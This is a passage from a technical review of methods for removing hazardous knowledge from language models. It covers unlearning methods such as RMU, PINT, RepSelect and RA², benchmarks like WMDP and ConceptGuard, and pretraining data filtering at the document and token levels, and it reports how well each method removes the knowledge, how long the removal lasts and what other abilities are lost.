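Guessing would give 25%. RMU cut Zephyr's advantage over guessing in biology from 38.7 percentage points to 6.2, a reduction of 84%, and lowered its MMLU score by one point. Zephyr's score on the chemistry questions, which RMU did not target, stayed at 45.8%. The best of three older methods reduced Zephyr's biology score only to 43.8% and lowered its MMLU score by almost seven points. The older methods were weak baselines, since two of the three came from research on image classifiers, but RMU was still a large improvement on them.

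Other researchers have not always got such good results from RMU. In *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation*, it lowered a model's MMLU score to 23.0%, no better than guessing, although the model's starting scores were nearly the same as Zephyr's. Unlearning results depend heavily on choices such as the layer and the values of $c$ and $\alpha$, so a poor score for a rival method may only mean that someone tuned it badly.

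### Why a small update may hide knowledge

RMU leaves most of a model's parameters unchanged. Suppose that the layers after the edited ones store much of the model's information about chess openings. If the edit garbles their input, the model will fail questions about openings even though those layers still store all of that information. The training objective rewards this as much as real erasure, because it measures only the activations at one layer. It also penalises any broader change that disturbs how the model processes ordinary text.

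Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge by training linear probes, which are simple programs, to pick out the right answer from a model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. Still, Li and colleagues wrote that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it, since it edits only three layers. As with CUT, further training could bring the knowledge back. Li and colleagues designed RMU for closed models, where the developer controls any further training and can apply unlearning last.

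More careful tuning does not solve the problem. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and treated Korean as the category to remove. They trained a reference model on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the reference model's next-token probabilities in both languages, until almost no difference remained. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had fully unlearned Korean, but with further training it picked up the language much faster than the reference model did.

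For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained another model to imitate the same outputs, starting from random parameters. It learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. The two imitators had behaved almost identically, so the difference in speed must have come from something that survived in the bilingual model's parameters. Lee and colleagues got the same result when they removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract. These experiments show that a model can match the reference model's behaviour while keeping much of what it was supposed to lose.

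### Copying the model after unlearning

Distillation means training one model to imitate another's outputs. Lee and colleagues found that it can make ordinary unlearning last longer, even without a reference model to imitate. They first used one of three existing methods, including gradient difference and RMU, to make a model unlearn either Korean or multiplication and division. Then they trained a new, randomly initialised model to imitate the unlearned one. The new model learns only from the old one's outputs, so it has little chance to pick up knowledge that no longer appears in them.

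The copies were much slower to relearn the removed ability than the models they had copied, and some were almost as slow as the reference model. The result still depended on how well the first step had worked. In the arithmetic experiment, the model's accuracy after RMU was 62% on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the problems it should have forgotten. After another method, which trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about the forget set, the figures were 80% and 1.3%. The copy of the RMU model was less robust than the copy of this second model, though still more robust than the RMU model itself.

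The drawback is the amount of computation, because the new model has to learn everything from the beginning. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) puts the computation on the order of pretraining, which makes the method much less attractive to a developer who turned to unlearning to avoid retraining. The method does save most of the labelling, since filtering requires a decision about every document in the training data, while Lee and colleagues needed labels for less than 0.01% of theirs.

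They also tested a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of starting again. It mixes the parameters with random noise:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the model's parameters after unlearning and $N$ is the noise. The parameter $\alpha$, unrelated to the $\alpha$ in RMU, runs from 0 for no damage to 1 for complete replacement, and $\beta$ scales the noise. The damaged model is then trained to imitate the undamaged one. More damage made the removal more durable but took longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computation.

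Those figures come from the language and arithmetic experiments. On WMDP, with a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, UNDO also made removal more durable, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods balanced durability and general performance about as well. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original training did. A large developer could afford to use more. Many developers already distill large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, and unlearning the category first would add little to their costs.

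### Newer methods

By 2026, several methods could bring WMDP scores close to guessing, so the main difference between them is how much they damage the model's other abilities. *SAUL* (2026) compares four methods on Zephyr-7B, each tuned so that the model scores about 25% on WMDP. The average WMDP scores differed by less than half a percentage point, but MMLU scores ranged from 41.4% to 54.2%. A method designed to resist relearning had the lowest MMLU score. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes a method that beat RMU on WMDP with models of 8 and 34 billion parameters and kept slightly more general knowledge.

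Shkabrii and colleagues introduced PINT in November 2026, arguing that RMU does more to a model than forgetting requires. Suppose a model should forget that an invented author's father was a florist and his mother designed games. RMU pushes the activations for both facts towards the same point, so the later layers can't distinguish the two parents. Shkabrii and colleagues think it is enough for the activations to carry no information about which word comes next in the forgotten text. After unlearning with PINT, a model answered that the father was an actor and the mother a professor of literature. Both answers were wrong but sensible, and a model that had never seen the author would also have made something up.

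To achieve this, PINT minimises a measure of statistical dependence called the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which is zero only when two things are completely independent. It applies the measure to the activations in the model's final layer, $Z$, and the token that actually comes next, $X$. As in RMU, a second loss keeps activations for the retain set close to the original. Shkabrii and colleagues proved that

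$$\text{EM} - \text{EM}_\perp \le C_\theta \sqrt{\text{HSIC}(Z, X)}$$

EM is the share of tokens in the forget set that the model predicts correctly. $\text{EM}_\perp$ is the share it would predict correctly without having memorized the text, which is above zero because words like "was" are easy to guess. $C_\theta$ is small when similar activations lead to similar predictions. If the dependence falls to zero, the model can do no better than guess. This is a stronger theoretical basis than most unlearning methods have, but it applies to the model's ability to reproduce the forget set and does not guarantee that the model has lost the same knowledge in other contexts.

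Shkabrii and colleagues then invented 1,024 people, each with an occupation and a university subject, and taught a model these facts. They tried to remove the occupations of 256 of the people while keeping their university subjects. Both RMU and PINT reduced accuracy on the occupations to about the level of guessing. RMU also reduced accuracy on the university subjects from 99% to 19%, while PINT kept it at 97%.

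The PINT paper compares PINT with six older methods, including gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and RMU, on eight tasks. To make the comparison fair, it covers about 2,400 settings in total and scores each method on its full range of trade-offs between forgetting and general ability, with 1 as a perfect score. PINT averaged 0.95 and the best older method averaged 0.90. But on questions about BBC news articles, no method, not even PINT, could forget as much as a retrained model without losing at least a third of its score on the material it should have kept.

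They also applied PINT to Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Its WMDP cybersecurity score fell from 53.0% to 27.6%, while its MMLU score fell only from 75.2% to 75.0%. Unlearning is therefore feasible at this scale, with very little loss of general knowledge, at least as measured by a multiple-choice exam. The test covered cybersecurity but not biology.

RepSelect addresses the problem of hidden knowledge more directly. Sondej and colleagues ran WMDP's biology text through Llama 3.1 8B and identified the directions in which the model's activations varied most. These directions had little to do with hazardous knowledge. They corresponded to common words such as "the" and broad terms such as "virus", and harmless text also activated them strongly. The weaker directions were more specific to the forget set. Older unlearning methods concentrated their changes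 in the strong, shared directions, which damages general ability. Later training tends to change the same directions, so it can easily undo the unlearning.

RepSelect therefore works out the change that would raise the loss on the forget set. Before applying that change, it shrinks the 512 strongest directions in it, reducing the strongest most. For example, a direction 20 times as strong as the weakest of the 512 is reduced to a twentieth of its size. The remaining change is mostly specific to the hazardous text. One run takes 5 to 20 minutes.

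Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with five older methods on three models and five removal tasks. Two of the tasks targeted bad habits, such as flattery, rather than knowledge. They stopped each method once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had shifted by a small fixed amount, so that a method could not score better by doing more damage. After attempts to restore what the models had lost, they measured how far the probability of the unwanted answers remained below its original level. In all 15 combinations of model and task, this reduction was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best older method. The MMLU scores of the models treated with RepSelect stayed within 1–2% of the originals.

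That advantage is so large partly because the limit on damage was strict. Under that limit, NPO and RMU barely changed Llama's answers about hazardous biology, so almost any real effect would be many times larger than theirs. The biology forget set was also small, at 567 short texts, and the researchers leave broader removal of hazardous knowledge to future work. Even so, the result challenges the conclusion that only something close to retraining can make removal last. Shkabrii and colleagues did not include RepSelect among the six methods they compared with PINT, so it is unclear whether RepSelect or PINT works better.

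## What harmless knowledge is lost along with the category?

A model that unlearns a dangerous category also loses some harmless knowledge, mostly in subjects close to that category. For example, a model that has unlearned hazardous biology is more likely to do poorly on a question about vaccines than on one about the French Revolution.

### Why nearby knowledge suffers

Harmful and harmless uses of a subject depend on many of the same parameters. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) gives three reasons why a model processes harmful and harmless requests on the same subject so similarly. The requests share vocabulary and phrasing. The model's early and middle layers mostly build general representations of words and concepts, so the two requests diverge clearly only in later layers. And a network represents more concepts than it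 has dimensions, so many of its units serve several concepts.

A little algebra shows how this affects unlearning. Part of a layer multiplies its input activations by a matrix of weights, $W$. If unlearning changes the matrix by $\Delta W$, the output for an input $h$ changes by $\Delta W h$. Suppose that the activations for a harmless text, $h_b$, partly coincide with those for a harmful one, $h_f$, so that $h_b = a h_f + r$. Here $a$ measures the overlap and $r$ is whatever is left. Then

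$$\Delta W h_b = a\,\Delta W h_f + \Delta W r$$

Unlearning works by making $\Delta W h_f$ large, so the output for the harmless text also changes unless the overlap is small or the last term cancels the other one. Training on a retain set makes this cancellation more likely, but mainly for texts like those in the set.

*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that a model's answers to harmless questions worsened most when its activations for those questions were closest to its activations for the data it was meant to forget.

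### How a good average hides the damage

Most papers measure collateral loss by the change in a model's score on MMLU, which has 14,042 test questions in 57 subjects. If the subjects were all the same size and a model fell from 60% to 25%, the level of guessing, in one of them, its average would fall by 35/57, or about 0.6 percentage points. The same drop in three subjects would lower the average by less than two points. Li and colleagues reported that RMU had lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score by one point. From that figure alone, readers could not tell whether the model had lost a little in every subject or nearly everything in one or two. *PreUnlearn* (2026) cites work by Ko and colleagues, who found that fixed tests such as MMLU can miss collateral damage.

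Damage can also depend on the text around a question. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked unlearned models which pigment makes plants green. A model treated with RMU correctly answered "chlorophyll". When they added a note that the question appeared in a biosecurity review, the same model wrote "This is a saaaa".

To measure this, Ling and colleagues altered MMLU questions in three ways that left the right answers unchanged. They replaced a wrong option with a term from the forgotten subject, put a WMDP question before the MMLU question, or added the label "biosecurity risk", even to a question about accounting. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Zephyr-7B, averaged over ten runs. RMU-LAT is a variant of RMU designed to make the removal last longer, and RA² is Ling and colleagues' own method.

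| Model | WMDP biology | Ordinary MMLU | Option replaced | WMDP question in front | "Biosecurity risk" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 | 53.1 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 | 50.2 |
| RMU-LAT | 30.6 | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 | 42.3 |
| RA² | 29.8 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 56.7 |

RMU lowered the model's score on ordinary MMLU questions by 1.6 points. When a WMDP question came first, the RMU model did little better than guessing, while the original model still got more than half of the questions right. Students and doctors also ask harmless questions alongside text about disease, so this loss may matter even if a developer doesn't mind a model becoming useless straight after a hazardous question. Adding just a label lowered RMU-LAT's score by almost 11 points.

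### Where the activations end up

Ling and colleagues attribute this damage to where unlearning moves the model's activations. With RMU, the activations for a harmless question that resembles the forget set can end up at the same random point as those for the hazardous text.

RA² instead moves the forget set's activations towards ones that the model already uses for harmless text. It collects 5,000 examples of these, called anchors, and minimises

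$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attr}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \alpha_j \big(1 - \cos(u, r_j)\big)\Big]$$

Here $u$ is the list of activations for a token in the forget set, and the $r_j$ are the few anchors nearest to it. The weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1 and are larger for closer anchors. The cosine is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction, so the loss falls as $u$ turns towards its anchors. As in RMU, a second loss keeps the activations for the retain set close to the original ones.

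The researchers then reversed the sign, so that training pushed the activations away from the anchors. The model forgot just as much hazardous biology and kept its ordinary MMLU score, but its accuracy after a WMDP question fell from 43.0% to 24.0%. This is good evidence that the direction of the change, rather than the amount of forgetting, caused the damage.

RA² reduces the loss of harmless knowledge but doesn't eliminate it. On Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, it lowered the ordinary MMLU score from 72.9% to 66.6% and accuracy after a WMDP question from 73.0% to 50.6%. RMU lowered them further, to 57.3% and 44.5%.

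A model that never learned the category is a better standard for judging unlearned models than the original model is. Ling and colleagues used two models that O'Brien and colleagues had trained for *Deep Ignorance*, one on data filtered to remove dual-use biology and one on data without that filter. Ling and colleagues gave these two models and the unlearned ones 3,000 MMLU questions, each following a WMDP question. Ignorance of dual-use biology should not change an answer about algebra, so the filtered and unfiltered models should respond alike. If an unlearned model responds very differently from both, the likely cause is a side effect of unlearning.

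Of the unlearned models, the one treated with RA² came closest to the two reference models. However, the evidence is a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of the models' answer probabilities. t-SNE does not preserve distances reliably, so the plot supports a ranking of the methods but does not measure the remaining gap. MUSE's test on the Harry Potter novels gives a rough idea of the gap. RA² left about as much knowledge of the novels as retraining without them did (26.6 against 29.2), but preserved less of the related knowledge that the model was supposed to keep (55.4 against 69.1).

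### Harmful and harmless uses of one concept

The questions in these tests are harmless and cover topics close to the category but outside it. Kale and Harris set a harder task in August 2026 with their benchmark ConceptGuard. A model has to stop using a concept harmfully but still use the same concept well. The benchmark has 2,583 pairs of harmful and benign answers covering 68 concepts. The largest are cybersecurity, with 302 pairs, and social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access), with 219. One pair contrasts a request for a script to steal users' data with a question about how to protect it. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers, and GPT-5 wrote a benign counterpart to each.

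Kale and Harris used three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned each model on both halves of the pairs, then tried to make it unlearn the harmful half with gradient ascent, SimNPO, RMU or UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of unwanted tokens. All four methods included a loss to protect the benign half. Another model, GPT-5.4, then rated how harmful the answers to harmful queries were and how helpful the answers to benign ones were, both from 0 to 1. "Contextual separation" is the difference between the two ratings, averaged over concepts:

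$$\text{CtxtSep} = \sum_c w_c\,(\text{Help}_c - \text{Harm}_c)$$

The weight $w_c$ is concept $c$'s share of the queries. A perfect model would score 1. A model that helped with everything would score about 0, as would one that produced only gibberish. The results for Llama were:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Harm | Help | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
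| Then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned on benign half and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on benign half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The RMU model's separation (helpfulness minus harmfulness) is 0.52 − 0.21 = 0.31, half that of the model trained only on the benign answers, which scored 0.67 − 0.05 = 0.62. Collateral loss and incomplete forgetting contribute almost equally to this gap, since the RMU model was 0.15 less helpful and 0.16 more harmful. Gradient ascent removed almost all of the harmfulness, but also most of the helpfulness.

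RMU did better on larger Qwen models, with separation rising from 0.26 on the smallest to 0.53 on the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. SimNPO scored 0.41 on both the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models.

Kale and Harris conclude that separation depends more on the concept and the model than on the method. On Llama, all four methods did best on encryption, social engineering and telecommunications, and automation was among the three worst concepts for all four. On the smallest Qwen model, automation was among the three best for three of the methods. The conclusion applies to which concepts a model separates well. The method still had a large effect on the overall score, which on the largest Qwen model ranged from 0.01 for gradient ascent to 0.53 for RMU.

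Some features of the experiment make these figures uncertain. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 write differently, so a model could tell the halves apart partly by style. The queries were also based on the training answers, so the test partly measures memorisation. And the methods used the same untuned settings.

### Protecting the directions that harmless text uses

Another way to limit collateral loss is to restrict the weight update, $\Delta W$. Null-space projection removes the part of the update that would act on harmless text. The null space of a matrix is the set of inputs that it turns into zero, so if a harmless activation $h_b$ lies in the null space of $\Delta W$, then $\Delta W h_b = 0$ and unlearning doesn't affect it at that layer.

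In practice, harmless texts use almost every direction at least slightly, so researchers look for the directions they use least. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, a study from November 2026, collects the retain set's activations as the columns of a matrix $H_R$. It then finds the eigenvectors of $H_R H_R^\top$ whose eigenvalues fall below a threshold $\gamma$. These are the directions in which the retain set has little activity, and $N$ is the projection onto them. An update $\Delta U$ restricted in this way satisfies

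$$\|\Delta U N H_R\|_F \le \sqrt{\gamma}\,\|\Delta U N\|_F$$

The left side is the total change to the retain set's activations, so a lower threshold protects them more. But the projection also restricts forgetting, because the update can act only on $N H_F$, the projected part of the forget set's activations $H_F$. If the forget set used only directions that the retain set also used heavily, $N H_F$ would be zero and the model could forget nothing. Greater overlap between harmful and harmless knowledge therefore reduces how much the method can remove.

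The study also gives an example of "over-forgetting." Gradient ascent lowered Zephyr-7B's average score on WMDP biology and cybersecurity from 54.5% to 24.5%, but it also lowered the MMLU score from 60.8% to 24.3%, so the model was guessing on both. With the better of the study's two null-space methods, the model scored 34.5% on WMDP and 49.3% on MMLU, against 35.6% and 42.4% with RMU. Null-space projection therefore had the better balance, but it still lowered the MMLU score by more than 11 points and left the WMDP score well above guessing. These MMLU losses are much larger than the one point that Li and colleagues reported for RMU on the same model, perhaps because this study focused on MMLU subjects close to biosecurity and cybersecurity.

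A projection protects only the kinds of text in its retain set. Ronchetti argues that general web text protects general abilities but leaves the harmless knowledge nearest to the category unprotected. Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning therefore calculates the protected directions from 2,076 benign ConceptGuard queries. It edits only parts of the network in the last quarter of the layers. In those parts, 8% of the dimensions were enough on average to capture 95% of the activity from 100 benign ConceptGuard queries, which left the other 92% available for unlearning.

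Ronchetti then used this restriction when training four small open-weight models with a capped form of gradient ascent on WMDP's cybersecurity text. The table shows percentages before and after this training.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
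| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |

All four models still answered more than 99% of the benign queries, though this figure counts any response that is not a refusal, correct or not. Qwen refused far more harmful requests after the treatment but lost little of its knowledge of hazardous cybersecurity. Granite did lose much of that knowledge, but its MMLU score fell by about twice as many points as its cybersecurity score. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers models towards refusing and does not erase the facts. SmolLM3's results support this explanation, because it almost never refused before the training, which therefore had little refusal behaviour to strengthen, and it still answered nearly everything afterwards.

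### Should a model lose the concept or only its harmful use?

Researchers disagree about what unlearning should achieve. Kale and Harris defend the narrower goal of preventing only harmful uses, because people need chemical synthesis, for example, in teaching and industry. WMDP instead scores a model as safer whenever it gets a hazardous question wrong, whoever might be asking. Ling and colleagues also want to remove the knowledge itself, and they count an answer as harmless only if it neither conveys that knowledge nor helps someone work it out. Their method therefore protects knowledge of subjects near the category, but not harmless uses of knowledge within it.

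The best argument for removing the whole concept is that an attacker can pose as a defender. The argument for the narrower goal is that removing the whole concept also takes useful knowledge away from everyone else, and the more valuable the concept, the greater the loss. The two positions are compatible if they apply to different material, as in Marshall and colleagues' proposal to remove only the catastrophic topics in biology. ConceptGuard does not cover inherently harmful concepts, such as explicit bioterrorism, but does cover more moderate harms such as fraud and disinformation.

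The narrower goal still involves removing knowledge only if the harmful use requires facts that harmless uses don't. If a detail matters only for stealing data, a model could lose it and still explain how to protect data. But if attack and defence require the same facts, the model has to keep them, and developers can only train it when to use them, much as they train it to refuse requests.

ConceptGuard's results seem to reflect how the models behave more than any loss of knowledge. Llama scored only 0.08 for harm before any fine-tuning, probably because Meta had already trained it to refuse such requests, not because it knew nothing about fraud or hacking. The model trained only on the benign half started from the same Llama, so its low harm score doesn't show ignorance either. Refusal training also achieved better separation than every unlearning method. Kale and Harris present it as a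 reference point, not a recommendation, because it used extra training examples and their test does not check whether a capability is gone.

A model that behaves this way may be good enough for a company that controls access to it, but for an open-weight model, settling for the narrower goal means losing the main advantage of removal.

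## Is it better to keep the category out before training?

With filtering, developers don't have to separate dangerous knowledge from harmless knowledge inside a trained model. The fullest public account of filtering a dangerous subject is O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*, a joint project of EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several models from scratch and changed only the filter, so they could compare each filtered model with an unfiltered one.

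### A filter in two stages

Each 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from about 410 million web documents. The last 50 billion, used in a stage called annealing, came from a smaller, higher-quality collection with much more scientific writing.

The filter began with a list of about 6,000 keywords, which a language model had compiled from research papers on the dual-use subjects that WMDP covers. A simple program flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms and passed the rest, more than 90% of the documents, using very little compute. On a labelled test set that included web pages, the list had a recall of 98% but a precision of only 44%, so most of what it flagged was harmless.

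O'Brien and colleagues then ran the flagged documents through a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. The examples that experts had labelled were all scientific papers, and a classifier trained only on papers might miss the same knowledge in another form. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite many of the papers as lectures, exams and articles. They also set the threshold for removing a document at a probability of just over 1% that it belonged to the category.

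In the annealing stage, the keyword list alone removed 9.36% of the documents. Adding the classifier cut this to 4.96%:

$$\frac{9.36 - 4.96}{9.36} \approx 0.47$$

The classifier spared about 47% of the documents that the list had flagged, or roughly 3.9 million out of a collection of 89 million. The researchers replaced the removed documents with spared ones, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

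Running both stages on all the data took 0.83% as much computation as training the model. About half of that went to generating synthetic training text for the classifier, which a developer would have to do only once. The percentage could therefore be lower for a larger model.

### What the filtered models knew

A model can beat guessing on WMDP's biology questions without reading the questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, and that three language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the answers. The researchers dropped the 405 questions that all three models got right without seeing the question. They also made a harder version of the test, in which the model never sees the four options together. They measure the probability the model gives each answer separately and count the most probable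 one as its choice. Guessing also scores 25% on this version.

The table shows percentages of correct answers. The last column is the average of MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU | Four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Keyword list only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
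| Keyword list, with the classifier added for annealing | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Keyword list and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

Adding the classifier for annealing gave the best balance. Compared with no filter, it halved the model's advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice questions, from 18.0 percentage points to 9.0. With the options hidden, it cut the advantage by 84%, from 11.3 points to 1.8. The filtered models still answered about a third of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so when O'Brien and colleagues describe the models' scores in a blog post as close to chance, that is true only with the options hidden. The models may have kept some of the knowledge, or they may have learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests, which the researchers suspect happened in another of their experiments.

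A filter might also lower a model's score by removing quizzes, which would leave the model unfamiliar with the format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues further trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 harmless multiple-choice examples. Both gained about two points on WMDP, so the gap between them remained.

The researchers also tried teaching a filtered model false biology, using papers that another model had rewritten to contain errors. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false papers often raised the model's WMDP scores. They suspect that text that merely sounded like biology helped the model guess.

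### What the filter took by mistake

Filtering did little damage on the general tests. The MMLU score fell by 1.7 points with the keyword list alone and by 0.1 with the classifier added for annealing. The average across the four tests rose, but nearly all of the rise came from one test, in which the model has to give the last word of a passage, so it isn't good evidence that filtering improves a model.

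These results leave out much of the collateral loss that matters most. O'Brien and colleagues scored harmless biology separately, but covered only school and college biology. They excluded virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlap so much with WMDP. Medical students and vaccine researchers would be the first to notice a loss in those subjects.

The filter removed some harmless text. Random samples of what the classifier rejected include a report on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about how to stop people copying software. The researchers think the rate of such mistakes was probably high, but they did not measure it on the real training data because labelling enough documents would have been too much work.

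O'Brien and colleagues removed close to a tenth of the documents with so little effect on general scores that they came to think removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. This is reasonable for a web-sized collection, where other documents repeat most facts. It is less convincing for a specialist subject with few documents, because a filter could remove most of them without changing an average score.

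### Durability and the open-book test

Filtering held up more than ten times longer than the post-training safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues compared it with, although enough further training can still restore the knowledge. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, said in a University of Oxford news release that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", which is a stronger claim than the paper's finding that the model resists relearning. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report in *DETER* that a developer can make removal even more durable by both filtering out the category and suppressing it during pretraining. They tested this on medical knowledge, in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

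A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of research papers. On the closed-book version, which showed only the question, the filtered models scored close to chance. On the open-book version, which also showed the abstract containing the answer, they scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model.

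This result is expected, since filtering removes facts about one subject but leaves the ability to read and reason. It matters because many models now search the web. The open-book test is a worst case, though, because it gives the model exactly the right passage. A real user would have to find that passage first, and the most dangerous details may be hard to find.

Circuit breaking, one of the post-training safeguards, did better here. It trains a model so that its activations become scrambled when it processes the forbidden subject, much as RMU does. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the abstract. On WMDP, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple choice, and filtering did slightly better when the options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining the two methods, but no combination withstood every attack they tried.

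The open-book result could be useful for a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could run one filtered model for everyone and connect it to a database of dual-use research only for users it trusts. The company then wouldn't have to train a second model for vetted scientists.

### Knowledge and tendencies

Two earlier studies suggested that filtering out harmful text could make a model less safe. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web text from 0 for safe to 5 for most harmful and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. They gave every model safety training, then trained it on harmless mathematics, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. The model trained on the ordinary mixture of text complied 38.8% of the time, and the one trained only on text rated 0 complied 43.8%.

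Maini and colleagues got better results by changing harmful text than by removing it. When they added versions that a language model had rewritten to explain the risks, the rate fell to 33.6%. Adding sample refusals and moral lessons as well lowered it to 20.0%. They concluded that "Safety is not about censorship", because a model trained without unsafe text has not learned how to respond to it.

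In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on clean web text plus different amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum with a lot of abusive content. Models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic text. The researchers then steered each model away from toxicity by shifting its activations as it generated text. After steering, models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text were less toxic than models trained on none.

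Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. Suppose that a model represents each concept $i$ as a direction $v_i$ among its activations, where every $v_i$ has length 1. They define the entanglement of a concept as

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Entanglement is 0 if a concept has its own direction and 1 if it shares one completely with another concept. In a tiny model with 12 features to store and four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as it appeared more often in the training data. A language model that has seen little abuse may likewise store toxicity along the same directions as unrelated concepts. Steering it away from toxicity would then disturb those concepts too.

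O'Brien and colleagues propose that both studies are right about tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, but that precise knowledge works differently. No filter can remove what a model needs to be rude, because it can use ordinary words that it learned anywhere. But only a few documents contain the long sequence of moves from a particular chess game, and a model that has seen none of those documents can hardly guess the moves.

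One test of the idea compared two of Maini and colleagues' models. When asked directly, the filtered model complied with no harmful requests, while the unfiltered one scored 0.16 for compliance. But when the prompt included examples of compliant answers, the filtered model scored 0.85 and the unfiltered one 0.67. The filtered model had little tendency to comply on its own but readily picked it up from the prompt. The comparison does not isolate the effect of filtering, because the filtered model's file name indicates that it had also trained on rewritten harmful text and sample refusals.

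The distinction between knowledge and tendencies fits the results so far, but O'Brien and colleagues present it as speculation. The studies also differ in data, tests and model size. If the distinction is correct, a developer who filters out dangerous biology should not expect the model to be less willing to help with other harmful requests, and would still need refusal training for those.

### Filtering words instead of documents

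Filtering whole documents is imprecise. An article about growing vegetables without soil may contain one sentence on food poisoning, and a document filter has to keep or discard the entire article. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned some French from the occasional quotation.

Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026). They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. These models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a harmless stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping biology, a neighbouring subject.

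The method has two versions. In loss masking, the model reads the medical words, but the training program ignores its predictions of them, so the model gets no practice in producing them. In removal, the training program also replaces the words with a blank marker, so the model never sees them. Masking keeps the sentence readable, but the model may still learn something from reading the medical words. Removal prevents this but leaves holes in the text.

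Rathi and Radford compared filtering individual tokens with filtering whole documents. They trained models with 521 million parameters and filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering left the model better at biology than document filtering did.

Their main measure is compute slowdown. They take a filtered model, measure its loss on medical text, and work out how much computation an unfiltered model would have needed to reach that loss. If $C$ is the computation that went into the filtered model, $L$ is its medical loss, and $C_{\text{base}}(L)$ is the computation at which unfiltered training reaches the same loss, then

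$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_{\text{base}}(L)}$$

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. A model trained with token removal therefore predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computation. The slowdown measures how little medicine the model learned in pretraining, and does not mean that teaching it medicine afterwards would take 7,000 times as long.

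The exact size of the 7,000-fold slowdown is uncertain because Rathi and Radford had to extend a trend line beyond their data to get it. Their largest model used hundreds of times as much computation as their smallest, so a 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model smaller than any in their series. The advantage of filtering tokens over filtering documents is much better established, because it appeared at every size they tried.

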